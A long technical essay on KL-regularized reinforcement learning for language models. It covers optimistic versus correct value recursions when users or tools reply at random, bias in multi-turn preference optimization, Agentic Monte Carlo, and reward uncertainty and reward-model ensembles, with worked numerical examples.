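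The size of this preference follows from the formula for KL divergence. If a fair coin decides which of two policies, π₁ and π₂, answers, the average reward of the resulting mixture m is halfway between theirs, but its penalty is lower than the average of their penalties. The reduction is β times the average of KL(π₁ ‖ m) and KL(π₂ ‖ m), which is positive whenever the two policies differ and never exceeds β log 2.

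We can still write J as the average of a modified reward, r − β log(π/π_ref), but that reward changes with the policy because it falls for a response as the model gives that response more often. This is a preference about the distribution of responses, not a preference for variable rewards, and it would remain if every reward were identical.

The best policy keeps some probability on every response that the reference policy might give, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that the policy cannot collapse onto a few responses. This guarantee is weak in practice because the probability can be tiny. In the fork, the tilted policy still gives the worthless response, but only about once in 700 attempts.

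### When the model lacks the control

The argument fails if the model picks the opening and something else picks the continuation. This can happen even without a user or tool, for example if software guides the first token with soft values and then lets the unmodified reference model finish. G then earns 0.8 on average, but its soft value is 1.427 because it is calculated as if the continuation would be guided too. The guided system picks G 84.7% of the time and earns 0.83 on average, less than the 0.9 that the reference model earns without guidance. The system has no more control over the reference model's sampling after the first token than it would over the random replies in the next section.

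The average reward used in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) is the right guide here, but it was the wrong one when the guidance also covered later tokens, because the correct formula depends on how the remaining tokens are generated.

A model may also be too weak to carry out the choice. G might be the start of an ambitious proof, which the model completes correctly half the time and cannot learn to complete more reliably. If c is the highest success rate it can reach after G, the opening is worth

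1.6c − 0.25 × [ c log 2c + (1 − c) log 2(1 − c) ],

for c between 0.5 and 0.998. This exceeds the value of S only if c is above about 63%. A model stuck at 55% should prefer S, although the formula for V, which assumes that any distribution over responses is attainable, still recommends G.

Ordinary training on the model's own responses offers some protection. If the model keeps failing after G, its average reward there falls, and training moves probability back to S. The danger is greater for methods that calculate a soft value from the reference model's rewards and use it as a target, because that calculation doesn't account for what the trained network can do. Selection can also make up for a lack of skill. If software draws two continuations after G and keeps the better one, a 50% success rate becomes 75%, and the average reward after G is 1.2. This requires a program that can recognize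 the better continuation, and it uses twice the computation.

A small β causes a further problem when the network cannot represent the exact tilted policy. With rewards of 1 and 0, that policy keeps all the correct answers in their original proportions, so it can be both accurate and varied. Suppose the network can instead represent one policy that is right 99% of the time at a divergence of 1 nat, and another that always gives the same correct answer at a divergence of 6 nats. The second policy scores higher on the objective once β falls below 0.002, because the penalty for its five extra nats is then smaller than its gain of one percentage point in accuracy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* predicts that a small β will therefore push such networks toward a narrow range of answers.

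### Should a model randomize at all?

In the fork, the tilted policy still picks S 15% of the time, so its average reward is 0.094 below the maximum of 1.6. That loss has nothing to do with risk, but someone might reasonably ask what benefit it brings. Korbak and colleagues hold that a model should keep its variety even if one text is the best. Several commenters disputed this when Korbak presented their paper on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment.

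Korbak's post describes a model that received a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Many sentences qualify, and repeating the word earns nothing extra, but the trained model wrote "Paris" as often as it could. When a commenter brought up exploration, Korbak replied that better exploration would not solve the problem, because "the optimal policy itself is the problem".

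The Paris example shows only that a policy can collapse to a single text without losing reward. All texts that mention Paris earn the same reward, so a policy that varies them earns just as much as one that repeats a single text.

One commenter replied that the best action is deterministic, and that a model should usually give the output that looks best given its beliefs. The commenter argued that people who want ten different samples should reward difference directly, for instance by asking for a solution on the assumption that the earlier attempts failed. The commenter thought staying close to web text was an arbitrary way to get variety, but still considered the KL penalty useful for keeping the model exploring and for slowing its changes so that the reward model can keep up. Another commenter agreed that collapse onto a bad output is harmful but saw no harm in collapse onto the best one.

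An example supports the case for rewarding variety directly. Suppose a model is 60% confident in one answer and 40% in another. With one attempt, it should always give the more likely answer. With two independent attempts, and credit if either is right, that policy succeeds 60% of the time, while the best random mixture succeeds 76% of the time. But if the model can see its first attempt, it can give the other answer next and succeed every time. Randomizing helps only when the attempts can't be coordinated, and even then the right mixture depends on the model's confidence and the number of attempts, neither of which the KL penalty takes into account.

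Korbak's best reply was that web text may already approximately reflect human knowledge and preferences, and that a good Bayesian shouldn't trust a reward model blindly. A third participant went further and doubted that people will ever give reliable feedback on whether a model is telling the truth about complex matters. On this view, the aim is to extract a particular conditional distribution from a model that predicts text, and a predictor should spread its probability wherever the world is uncertain. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) develops the same case for KL penalties, because the useful conditionals are usually ones where nobody wants the reward maximized without limit, but adds that in practice an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training at the same divergence.

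These replies justify staying near the reference model when the reward is doubtful, but they don't support the original claim that a model should randomize when the reward is known to be right. For a problem with a single checkable answer, such as the shortest path through a maze, the commenters have the better argument. For open-ended writing, variety may be part of what people want, but if so, a reward that scores each text separately fails to measure it.

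Later work supports both positions. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that without a KL term, the diversity of a model's outputs declines continuously during training. Adding the term preserves some of a capable base model's diversity but lowers training accuracy, and it may hold back a weak base model. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a run of about a million episodes with β = 0, in which the reward climbed while the divergence rose and then fluctuated, and describes this as healthy. The two findings are compatible because a rising reward is little evidence of diverse outputs.

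*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) agrees with Korbak about the cause of collapse and with his critics about the remedy. It argues that the average-reward objective creates the pressure to collapse and that the KL term only opposes that pressure. Its method divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, which leads to probabilities proportional to reward. In the fork, the policy would pick S 38% of the time and the response worth 1.6 the other 62%. The variety no longer depends on the reference model, but the policy gives up more reward than the tilted policy does, so the method suits tasks where people want a range of good answers.

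Korbak eventually described the disagreement as mostly philosophical, depending on whether a language model is supposed to be a decision-maker acting in a world or a model of a distribution over texts. When a commenter asked about models that query a search engine or talk with a person, he granted that one arguably wants reinforcement learning to find a single best action in each situation.

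## When users or tools reply at random

A language model working as an agent alternates between writing a turn and receiving a reply, such as a customer's answer or a tool's output. The reply enters the context as text, but the model did not choose it. If replies vary, the same turn can lead to different next texts, and the deterministic recursion for soft values no longer applies. Two recursions extend it, which agree when every reply is certain but can favor opposite actions when replies are random.

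### Two ways to average over replies

Nothing arrives from outside while the model is writing a turn, so a whole turn can count as one action *a*. The environment then draws a reply, and the context grows to the next state *s′*. If E_env is the average over the possible replies, the correct recursion is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E_env[ V(s′) ],

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) exp( Q(s, a)/β ).

The exponential average applies only to the model's own turns, whose probabilities training can change, subject to the KL penalty. Replies from users and tools get an ordinary average, because training cannot change how they respond to a given turn.

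The optimistic backup keeps the second line but replaces the first with

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log E_env[ exp( V(s′)/β ) ].

This treats replies as if the model could steer them too. An exponential average is never below the plain average, so the optimistic Q is never too low. When β is large, it is too high by about the variance of V(s′) divided by 2β, by the same expansion as for the reference policy's reward. The error is therefore largest when V(s′) varies a lot between replies and the penalty is weak.

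The two recursions don't have consistent names in the literature. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) derive the optimistic backup as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and warn that it is risk-seeking when the environment is random. Levine also uses that name for the version with the plain average.

### A fork settled by the environment

In this variant of the previous section's fork, β is 0.25 and the environment determines what follows G. Opening with S still earns 1, but opening with G now draws a reply that leads to a reward of 1.6 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the model does next. G is therefore worth 0.8 on average, but the optimistic backup gives it a value of 1.427, as if the model were still choosing the continuation.

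| Policy | Probability of G | Average reward | Objective | Value according to its recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.900 | – |
| Correct recursion | 0.310 | 0.938 | 0.919 | 0.919 |
| Optimistic backup | 0.847 | 0.831 | 0.765 | 1.295 |

The optimistic policy earns less reward than the untrained reference policy and also incurs a KL penalty of 0.066. Its recursion still gives a value of 1.295, well above the 0.919 that the best policy can achieve.

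Lowering β increases the damage. At β = 0.1, the correct policy earns 0.976 and the optimistic one 0.801. G is better than S on average only if its chance of earning 1.6 exceeds 62.5%, but the optimistic backup favors G once that chance exceeds 8.9% at β = 0.25, or 0.25% at β = 0.1.

Bad outcomes have little effect on the optimistic value. Suppose the unlucky reply gives a reward of −10 instead of 0. The average reward after G falls from 0.8 to −4.2, but the optimistic value falls only from 1.4271 to 1.4267. The optimistic policy still picks G 84.6% of the time and gets an average reward of −3.40, while the correct policy picks G about once in a billion attempts. This happens because, as Levine explains, one very good outcome can dominate the exponential average even when terrible outcomes are likely.

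### How conditioning on success changes the world

The optimistic backup follows from applying Bayes' rule to a trajectory, the complete sequence of turns and replies. In Levine's model, each step has a success event whose probability is the exponential of its reward. With rewards divided by β, conditioning on success at every step multiplies each trajectory's original probability by exp(R/β), where R is its total reward, and renormalizes. Because the original probability includes the environment's replies, conditioning makes favorable replies more likely, as well as favorable actions.

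If a program applies rejection sampling to the fork after subtracting 1.6 from every reward, it will keep every run with a lucky reply, 9.1% of runs that open with S, and 0.17% of runs with an unlucky reply. Among the kept runs, 84.7% open with G, and 99.8% of those had the lucky reply. A policy that copies the actions in the kept runs will also pick G 84.7% of the time, but only half of its runs that open with G will get the lucky reply.

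Levine describes the conditioned trajectory as the plan of an agent that can alter the environment but is penalized for departing from the environment's true behavior. Up to rounding, the 1.295 is the imagined average reward of 1.506 minus penalties of 0.066 for changing the first choice and 0.144 for changing the reply. The real agent can change its first choice but not the reply.

Levine corrects this by considering only trajectory distributions that use the true reply probabilities and looking for the one closest, in KL divergence, to the conditioned distribution. The reply probabilities then appear in both the numerator and denominator of the log-ratio, so they cancel. This leaves the expected reward minus the penalty on the policy's own choices. Solving this backward from the last step gives the plain average over replies.

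In variational inference terms, the KL-regularized objective is still a lower bound on β times the log-probability of success, up to a constant. When replies are deterministic, the best policy attains equality. In the random fork, the best policy falls 0.376 short of equality, because no policy can reproduce the distribution of replies conditioned on success.

The exponential average is the right calculation when rewards are log-probabilities of an event someone wants to bring about, which is how Fu and colleagues define them. The exponential of the value is then a real probability, and averaging it over replies gives the event's chance of happening if the original policy continues. If the percentages in the rejection-sampling example were real chances of satisfying a customer, G would succeed 50% of the time and S only 9%, so favoring G would make sense. The optimism arises when people care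 about the reward itself. Even so, Fu and colleagues consider a variational version more appropriate when the environment is random.

The optimistic recursion is also harder to learn. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, studies algorithms that must estimate the reply probabilities from samples. Drawing on earlier lower bounds, Liu notes that learning the optimistic recursion takes a number of samples exponential in H/β, where H is the effective number of steps and each reward is at most 1. For the correct recursion, Liu proves that roughly

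KH³ / ( ε max(ε, β) )

samples are enough when ε is small, where K is the number of state–action pairs and ε is the acceptable shortfall. No algorithm can do substantially better. The fork suggests why the optimistic recursion needs so many more. At β = 0.1, a lucky reply with a probability of 0.25% can decide which action it favors, and an observer needs about 400 replies on average to see one.

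Some researchers deliberately build in optimism. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines value functions that average over a more favorable auxiliary distribution instead of the ordinary one, with exponential weights in the entropic case. This may help when several agents learn together, since the others may come to behave as well as the optimist assumes, but a stranger or a website has no such reason to improve.

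### Why the order of replies matters

For a model that writes one turn, receives a reply and writes a second turn, with all the reward at the end, the correct value of the prompt is

V = β log E_ref[ exp( E_env[ log E_ref[ exp(r/β) ] ] ) ].

The outer reference average covers the first turn and the inner one covers the second. If the reply is deterministic, the middle exponential and logarithm cancel, and the two reference averages merge into a single partition function. If replies are random, the plain average over them sits between the exponential and the logarithm and keeps them from cancelling. Each state still has its own partition function, but no single one covers the whole conversation.

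Suppose a user flips a fair coin and the model earns 1 for naming the result. The reference policy names each side half the time, and β is 0.25. If the user reveals the result first, the model can match it, and the value is 0.831. If the model must answer first, either answer earns 0.5 on average, and the value is 0.5. The reference policy earns 1 half the time in both cases, so a single certainty equivalent of its rewards gives 0.831 for both, which is correct only if the user reveals the result first. By contrast, when the model controlled every token, it didn't matter whether the gambler learned an intermediate result early.

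Liu shows that when replies are random, a policy still falls short of the best value by β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy, summed over the states it visits. In the random fork, the optimistic policy's divergence from the correct one is 0.620 nats, which gives a shortfall of 0.155. Up to rounding, this matches the gap between the best value, 0.919, and the optimistic policy's value, 0.765. The replies add nothing to the divergence because both policies face the same environment.

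These results bear on the commenter's question to Korbak about models that interact with outside systems. The commenter argued that the best policy then differs from generating the right distribution of text, because some of the text comes from the environment. Korbak replied that a policy amounts to a collection of distributions, one for each state. A separate tilted distribution for each state is correct, but it must use future values that are plain averages over replies. Applying Bayes' rule to the whole transcript as one piece of text gives different distributions. Random replies do not by themselves cause the collapse onto the best action that Korbak accepted in this setting. In the fork, the correct policy still picks G 31% of the time and becomes deterministic only as β approaches zero.

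### What policy-gradient training does

Policy-gradient training on the stated objective avoids the optimistic error. The model interacts with the environment, and training adjusts the log-probabilities of the model's own tokens according to the total reward minus the KL penalty. The probability of each reply to a given turn doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. Lucky replies appear in the data as often as they occur in the environment, so the training is risk-neutral toward the environment.

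Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this setup in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* and maximize the plain expected reward at the end of an interaction. Replies from the environment enter the model's history, but the algorithm doesn't count their tokens as actions. The stated objective has no KL term, so it involves no exponential average.

If there is a KL penalty, it should also leave out reply tokens. In theory their probabilities cancel, because the same environment produces the replies under both policies. But software that passes a full transcript through two language models will compute the probability each model assigns to the reply, and these can differ. Averaged over real replies, their log-ratio measures how much better the fine-tuned model predicts the replies than the reference model does, so including it would penalize the model for getting better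 at predicting users and tools. This mistake changes the objective, but it is different from the optimistic backup, and leaving out the reply tokens doesn't by itself fix a method that is optimistic for other reasons.

Random replies also add noise. *Turn-PPO* (2025) points out that agents cannot fully control their interactions with the environment. This raises the sampling variance and destabilizes GRPO's estimates of how good each response was. In the fork, the average reward over eight conversations that open with G has a standard error of 0.28, larger than the true difference of 0.2 between G and S. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes 64 conversations. *Turn-PPO* returns to PPO, which learns a value function, and applies it to whole turns instead of single tokens.

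Ren and colleagues measured how such a learned value changed during 2,048 trajectories of a search agent. In the median trajectory, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the value's variance. This fits the idea that replies provide much of the information about how a task will end, but it doesn't prove that the replies are random. A search engine may return the same page every time it gets a particular query, and a model that has never tried that query still learns something from the result.

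Policy gradients are no longer risk-neutral if training replaces the reward with an exponential utility. As the previous section described, this can help a model find rare good answers when nothing outside the model is random. In the random fork, the exponential-utility objective at β = 0.25 scores "always G" at 1.427 and "always S" at 1, so its optimum is always G, even though that earns 0.8 on average and always S earns 1. Improving the policy on this objective therefore no longer removes the danger.

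Methods that compute soft values from complete runs make the same error. Q♯, for example, relies on a formula that holds for deterministic transitions. If it were applied unchanged to conversations with random replies, its predicted distribution would mix the model's choices with the randomness of the replies. The exponential average would then treat both as if the model controlled them, and the guided model would pick G 84.7% of the time.

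### Multi-turn preference optimization

Direct preference optimization has a related problem. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to models that solve mathematics problems by writing code, reading the output and continuing. The paper starts from the correct recursion, in which β times the optimal policy's log-ratio for a turn is Q(s, a) − V(s) and, for every turn before the last, Q(s, a) is the plain average of the next state's value.

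When replies are certain, adding these differences over a conversation cancels all the intermediate values. When replies are random, the average next value differs from the one that actually occurs, so a remainder is left. If u is the total reward of a conversation and s_h is its state at turn h, then

u = β Σ_h log( π*(a_h | s_h) / π_ref(a_h | s_h) ) + V(s_1) + C,

C = Σ_h ( V(s_{h+1}) − E_env[ V(s_{h+1}) ] ).

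As with single responses, the term V(s_1) cancels when people compare two conversations that share a prompt, but the remainder C does not. C is the total amount by which replies turned out, by chance, better or worse than average. Xiong and colleagues show that, with at least 90% probability, the size of C is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of its terms.

In the random fork, β times the log-ratio is −0.119 for G and 0.081 for S. C is 0 after S, but after G it is 0.8 with a lucky reply and −0.8 with an unlucky one. Two conversations that open with G and get different replies therefore have the same log-ratio, but their rewards differ by 1.6.

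The loss in Xiong and colleagues' method, M-DPO, adds up the log-ratios of the model's own turns and omits C. They state that this loss is valid only for deterministic transitions. Their application mostly meets this condition because the same code normally produces the same output. Their framework raised a seven-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1 model's GSM8K score from 77.5% after supervised fine-tuning alone to 83.9%, and its MATH score by 5.1 points to 51.2%. A nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model gained 2.2 points on GSM8K and 3.5 on MATH.

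Xiong and colleagues warn that for conversations with a person or another language model, the loss is biased and doesn't lead to the optimal policy. The fork shows how this can happen. Suppose people compare many pairs of conversations, one opening with S and the other with G, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. They prefer G 64.6% of the time after a lucky reply and 26.9% after an unlucky one, which averages 45.7%. M-DPO uses a single margin between G and S for both cases, so it fits the average. The margin is then −0.171 instead of the correct −0.2, and the policy picks G 33.5% of the time instead of 31.0%.

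This bias is mild and differs from the optimistic backup's. It arises because the logistic curve flattens out for large differences in reward. If G loses 10 after an unlucky reply, people almost never prefer that conversation, but the probability that they prefer it can't fall below zero. M-DPO is then too bold, picking G 4.9% of the time and earning 0.74 on average, while the correct policy earns 1. Ignoring luck can also make preference training too cautious. If G earns 30 with a probability of 5% and nothing otherwise, its average reward is 1.5, but people prefer S in most comparisons, so M-DPO learns to favor S.

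To fix this, Xiong and colleagues suggest training a value network with the correct recursion, estimating C from sampled replies, and using that estimate to adjust the margin in each comparison. They leave this for future work and note that it would blur the distinction between direct preference methods and ordinary reinforcement learning.

Related methods leave the same gap. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) lists M-DPO alongside DMPO, another adaptation of preference optimization to agents. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) uses a multi-turn version of the loss that counts only the agent's tokens, but the randomness of the environment's replies still affects which conversation is preferred. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) allows for random transitions and uses Q-values for expected long-term outcomes, but it implements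 only the single-turn case. "Optimistic" in its title refers to an optimization technique, not to the optimistic backup.

### Agentic Monte Carlo

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses the tilted trajectory distribution to improve agents whose weights are inaccessible. The method, AMC, runs 15 copies of an agent in parallel. At a few chosen steps, a separate value network scores each unfinished run. AMC then draws 15 runs from the current ones with replacement, favoring high scores, which drops some runs and duplicates others. With exact soft values and enough runs, the finished runs would follow the tilted trajectory distribution.

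Hwang and colleagues fold the environment's transitions into the policy to simplify the mathematics. The reference "policy" produces both the agent's actions and the replies, and the soft value is an exponential average over both. When replies are random, this average is the optimistic backup. In the notation used here, each step multiplies a run's weight by exp((r + V(s′) − V(s))/β), where s′ already includes the reply. A run that received a good reply by chance therefore gets more copies, whether or not its action was good.

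The practical algorithm departs from this formula in two ways. First, the value network is trained with squared error to predict the reward of a single run, so it estimates a plain average instead of a soft value. On the SciWorld benchmark, the plain average scored 0.347 and a closer approximation to the soft value scored 0.332, a difference within the margin of error. Second, the training data include only the best of three runs for each task, or the best of eight in TextCraft, which restores some of the optimism. In the random fork, 97% of the retained runs that open with G would have had the lucky reply, and their average reward would be 1.56, higher than G's optimistic value of 1.427.

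Hwang and colleagues tested AMC on simulated online shopping (WebShop), elementary science experiments (SciWorld) and Minecraft-style crafting (TextCraft). Both AMC and the best-of-15 baseline return the run with the highest reward.

| Environment | Agent | One run | Best of 15 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.625 |
| WebShop | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
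| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.013 | 0.311 | 0.347 |
| SciWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
| TextCraft | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

AMC beat the baseline in eight of the nine comparisons. Hwang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 was already so good at TextCraft that AMC sometimes discarded promising runs. They also compared AMC with GRPO on SciWorld, using the same three-billion-parameter model. With five runs, AMC scored 0.133, against 0.185 for the best of five GRPO runs. With 20 runs, it scored 0.216 against 0.187. Training cost about $148 for AMC and $395 for GRPO.

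These results provide little evidence about random replies, because the test environments appear to be largely deterministic. TextCraft applies fixed recipes, WebShop returns pages in response to searches and clicks, and SciWorld is a text simulator that gives points for completing set stages of an experiment. Two smaller tests use a weather service and a film database. Hwang and colleagues call tool interactions "possibly stochastic" in general, but they don't report whether the same actions always get the same replies in these environments. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds to account for randomness in the model's generation.

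If replies were random, the meaning of a score would depend on how people use the chosen run. Suppose 15 agents work in separate copies of the random fork and only the best outcome counts. At least one of them opens with G and gets the lucky reply 98.7% of the time, so choosing the best run is a real gain. But if the copies are only rehearsals, and the winning opening is then used again with a new random reply, that opening is G 98.7% of the time and the average reward is 0.80. The best-of-15 baseline has the same weakness, which matters in a live conversation because the customer allows only one attempt.

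AMC could avoid the optimistic error by weighting runs before each reply arrives. It would multiply each run's weight by exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β), with Q and V from the correct recursion, so that two runs with the same history and action get the same weight whatever the environment does next. AMC would also have to use these weights for its final choice, since picking the highest reward would again favor runs that received lucky replies. A simpler check on existing results would be to replay the winning actions in a fresh copy of the environment and see whether they score the same.

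## Uncertain rewards and varied prompts

Even when a model writes its whole response without interruption, two sources of uncertainty are outside its control. The score may be a noisy or doubtful measure of the response's worth, and users choose the prompt. The KL-regularized objective takes a plain average over both. Extending the exponential average to either one causes the same kind of error as the optimistic backup did for random replies.

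### Three scores for an uncertain response

Suppose that the reward r of a given response is random, with distribution p, mean μ and standard deviation σ. The spread may come from noise, as when raters disagree or a test passes on one run and fails on the next. It may also come from ignorance, as when a reward model has seen few similar responses. Averaging the objective over p gives

E_p[ J(π) ] = E_π[ μ(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

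because the objective is linear in the reward and the penalty doesn't depend on it. The best policy therefore tilts by exp(μ/β), and σ has no effect.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive two alternatives to the mean. One follows the Bayesian reading of fine-tuning, in which exp(r/β) is a response's probability of success. If r is unknown, that probability is the average of exp(r/β) over p. Converting that average back into a reward gives the optimistic score,

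r_opt = β log E_p[ exp(r/β) ].

The other alternative introduces an adversary who can distort p, at a penalty of β per nat. The worst case is the risk-averse certainty equivalent of the uncertain reward,

r_pess = −β log E_p[ exp(−r/β) ].

If the reward is normally distributed, the two scores are exactly μ + σ²/(2β) and μ − σ²/(2β). Either can replace r in the objective, and the formula for the tilted policy still applies.

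For example, suppose β is 0.5 and the reference policy gives two responses equal probability. The reward of one is well known (mean 1, standard deviation 0.1), and the reward of the other is poorly known (mean 0.8, standard deviation 1). The last two columns of the table use the mean rewards, whichever score the policy was trained on.

| Score used in training | Well-known response | Poorly known response | Probability of the poorly known one | Average reward | Objective |
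|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.8 | 0.401 | 0.920 | 0.910 |
| Optimistic | 1.01 | 1.8 | 0.829 | 0.834 | 0.716 |
| Pessimistic | 0.99 | −0.2 | 0.085 | 0.983 | 0.782 |

The optimistic score reverses the ranking because the possibility of a very high reward outweighs the lower mean. The pessimistic policy earns the highest average reward, but only because it moves further from the reference policy, toward a response that also has the higher mean. If the means are right, both corrections score lower on the objective than the untrained reference policy, which scores 0.9.

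Hahami and colleagues call the optimistic score "Bayesian-optimal" under the assumed success probabilities, for someone unconcerned with robustness. But if people care about the reward itself, the plain average is the right score, as it is with random replies.

"Risk-aware" training can also refer to a different source of risk. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a risk measure to limit drift from the reference model. This measure covers variation from token sampling and takes the reward of a finished response as given, so it would ignore the difference in σ between the two responses above.

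### How noisy scores produce optimism by accident

Software can end up using the optimistic score even if nobody chose it. Suppose a program scores each sampled response once, with fresh noise, and weights the response by exp(r/β), where r is that score. Over many samples of the same response, the average weight is E_p[exp(r/β)], which equals exp(r_opt/β). The program therefore favors responses with noisy scores.

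Suppose a flaky test passes a broken program 10% of the time, so the program earns a reward of 1 when it passes and 0 otherwise, while another program reliably earns partial credit of 0.5. At β = 0.1, the broken program's optimistic score is 0.770, so exponential weighting gives it about 15 times as much weight as the other program. Its mean reward is only 0.1, and its pessimistic score is 0.011.

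Rejection sampling makes this error if it scores each response once. Q♯ would too, because its predicted distribution of final scores would include the noise. In A*-PO, the noise inflates the estimate of V(x), which lowers the target log-ratio of every response to the prompt by the same amount. Policy-gradient training multiplies the gradient by the score without exponentiating it, so independent noise makes the updates more erratic but cancels on average.

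Noise in the scores can also lead to predicted gains that don't exist. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much reward ideal training can add, using only scored responses from the reference model. The estimator exponentiates the scores and treats them as fixed. Suppose every response is equally good, but the scores contain normal noise with standard deviation σ = 1. At β = 0.5, the predicted gain would approach σ²/β = 2, although no gain is possible.

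Averaging n independent scores of the same response before exponentiating reduces the inflation from σ²/(2β) to σ²/(2βn), so ten scores would cut the poorly known response's inflation from 1 to 0.1. Averaging reduces only noise, so it doesn't help when a fixed reward model overrates a response and gives it the same wrong score every time.

### Combining several reward models

To measure ignorance, researchers often train an ensemble of reward models that differ in their random seeds or training data, and use the disagreement among them to estimate σ. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested combining the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance.

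Hahami and colleagues show how the pessimistic score relates to the mean, the minimum and the variance rule. As β grows, the adversary is penalized more for distorting p, and the score approaches the mean. As β shrinks to zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the model that gives the lowest reward, so the score approaches the minimum. For normally distributed rewards, the score equals the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

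Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 1 and the other two score it −1. The mean score is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

| β | Mean | Mean − variance/(2β) | Exact pessimistic score | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.536 | 0.531 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.04 | −0.231 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | −2.6 | −0.839 | −1 |

The variance rule is accurate when β is large. At β = 0.5 its score is too high, because the variance doesn't capture the long lower tail that the two critics create. At β = 0.1 its score is far too low, well below that of any model in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues warn about this but still recommend the variance rule as a default, because the usual small ensembles give poor estimates of the finer shape of the distribution. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

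Each reward model r_i has its own tilted policy. Training on the mean score gives the normalized geometric mean of these policies, so a response must score well across the reward models to become likely. Training on the optimistic score, which comes from averaging exp(r_i/β), gives a mixture of the policies weighted by their partition functions, so one very high score is enough to make a response likely. Under the pessimistic score, one very low score is enough to make a response unlikely.

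Preference data don't provide the common zero point needed to compare scores across models. If an ensemble uses the minimum score, and one model's scores for a prompt are all 10 points lower than the others' only because its zero point differs, the minimum always comes from that model and the rest have no influence. To prevent this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add a training term that pulls the sum of the scores for each pair of responses toward zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) instead subtracts a baseline for each prompt from the implicit reward of every DPO model in an ensemble, then uses the minimum in the usual KL-regularized objective.

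The adversary's β also does not have to equal the weight on the KL penalty. Hahami and colleagues set them equal for simplicity, which leaves one fewer setting to tune, but they report no experiments. In one earlier set of successful runs, Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 with a KL weight of 0.01. Setting β equal to that weight would have given λ = 50.

### Experiments with ensembles and caution

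In an early study with encouraging results, Coste and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. They trained five much smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of responses, which let them compare the score that training optimized with the larger model's "true" score. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters.

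The experiments with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score, used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Compared with single models, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final true score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy labels. The minimum and the variance rule prevented the true score from falling as n increased, but the mean did not when labels were noisy.

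In PPO training, the two pessimistic rules, the minimum and the variance rule, reduced this kind of decline, and adding a KL weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, eliminating the decline required a KL weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five T5 language models with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each, giving 25 per task and model size. These reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two from different pretraining runs were each used to pick the best of 16 summaries, their choices differed more than half the time.

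Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs did best. In a summarization task with best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by the mean score of five such models beat the supervised model's 90% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for five models that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for a single model. Using the minimum score was generally worse than the other ways of combining scores.

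Even in the most diverse ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. Training a dialogue model for helpfulness raised the share of answers formatted as lists to about 50%, compared with 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. Summarization models trained for quality wrote summaries twice as long, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter ones that left out numbers. All the reward models gave these patterns high scores, so a pessimistic rule had little disagreement to penalize.

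The two studies differ in what counts as an error. In Coste and colleagues' setup, the true reward is a neural network trained on human preferences, so any bias it shares with the smaller models isn't counted as an error. Their results provide good evidence that ensembles filter out independent errors, but little evidence about biases that reward models share.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if n reward models are independent draws from the same training process, the policy trained on their mean approaches the policy for the average reward model over that process, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If that average is correct, the errors eventually disappear, but any bias the models share remains however many there are. Convergence may also be slow when β is small. The error bound includes a constant that can be as large as exp(2R/β)/β when all scores lie between −R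 and R. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about five billion, so the bound is too loose to be useful for an ensemble of five.

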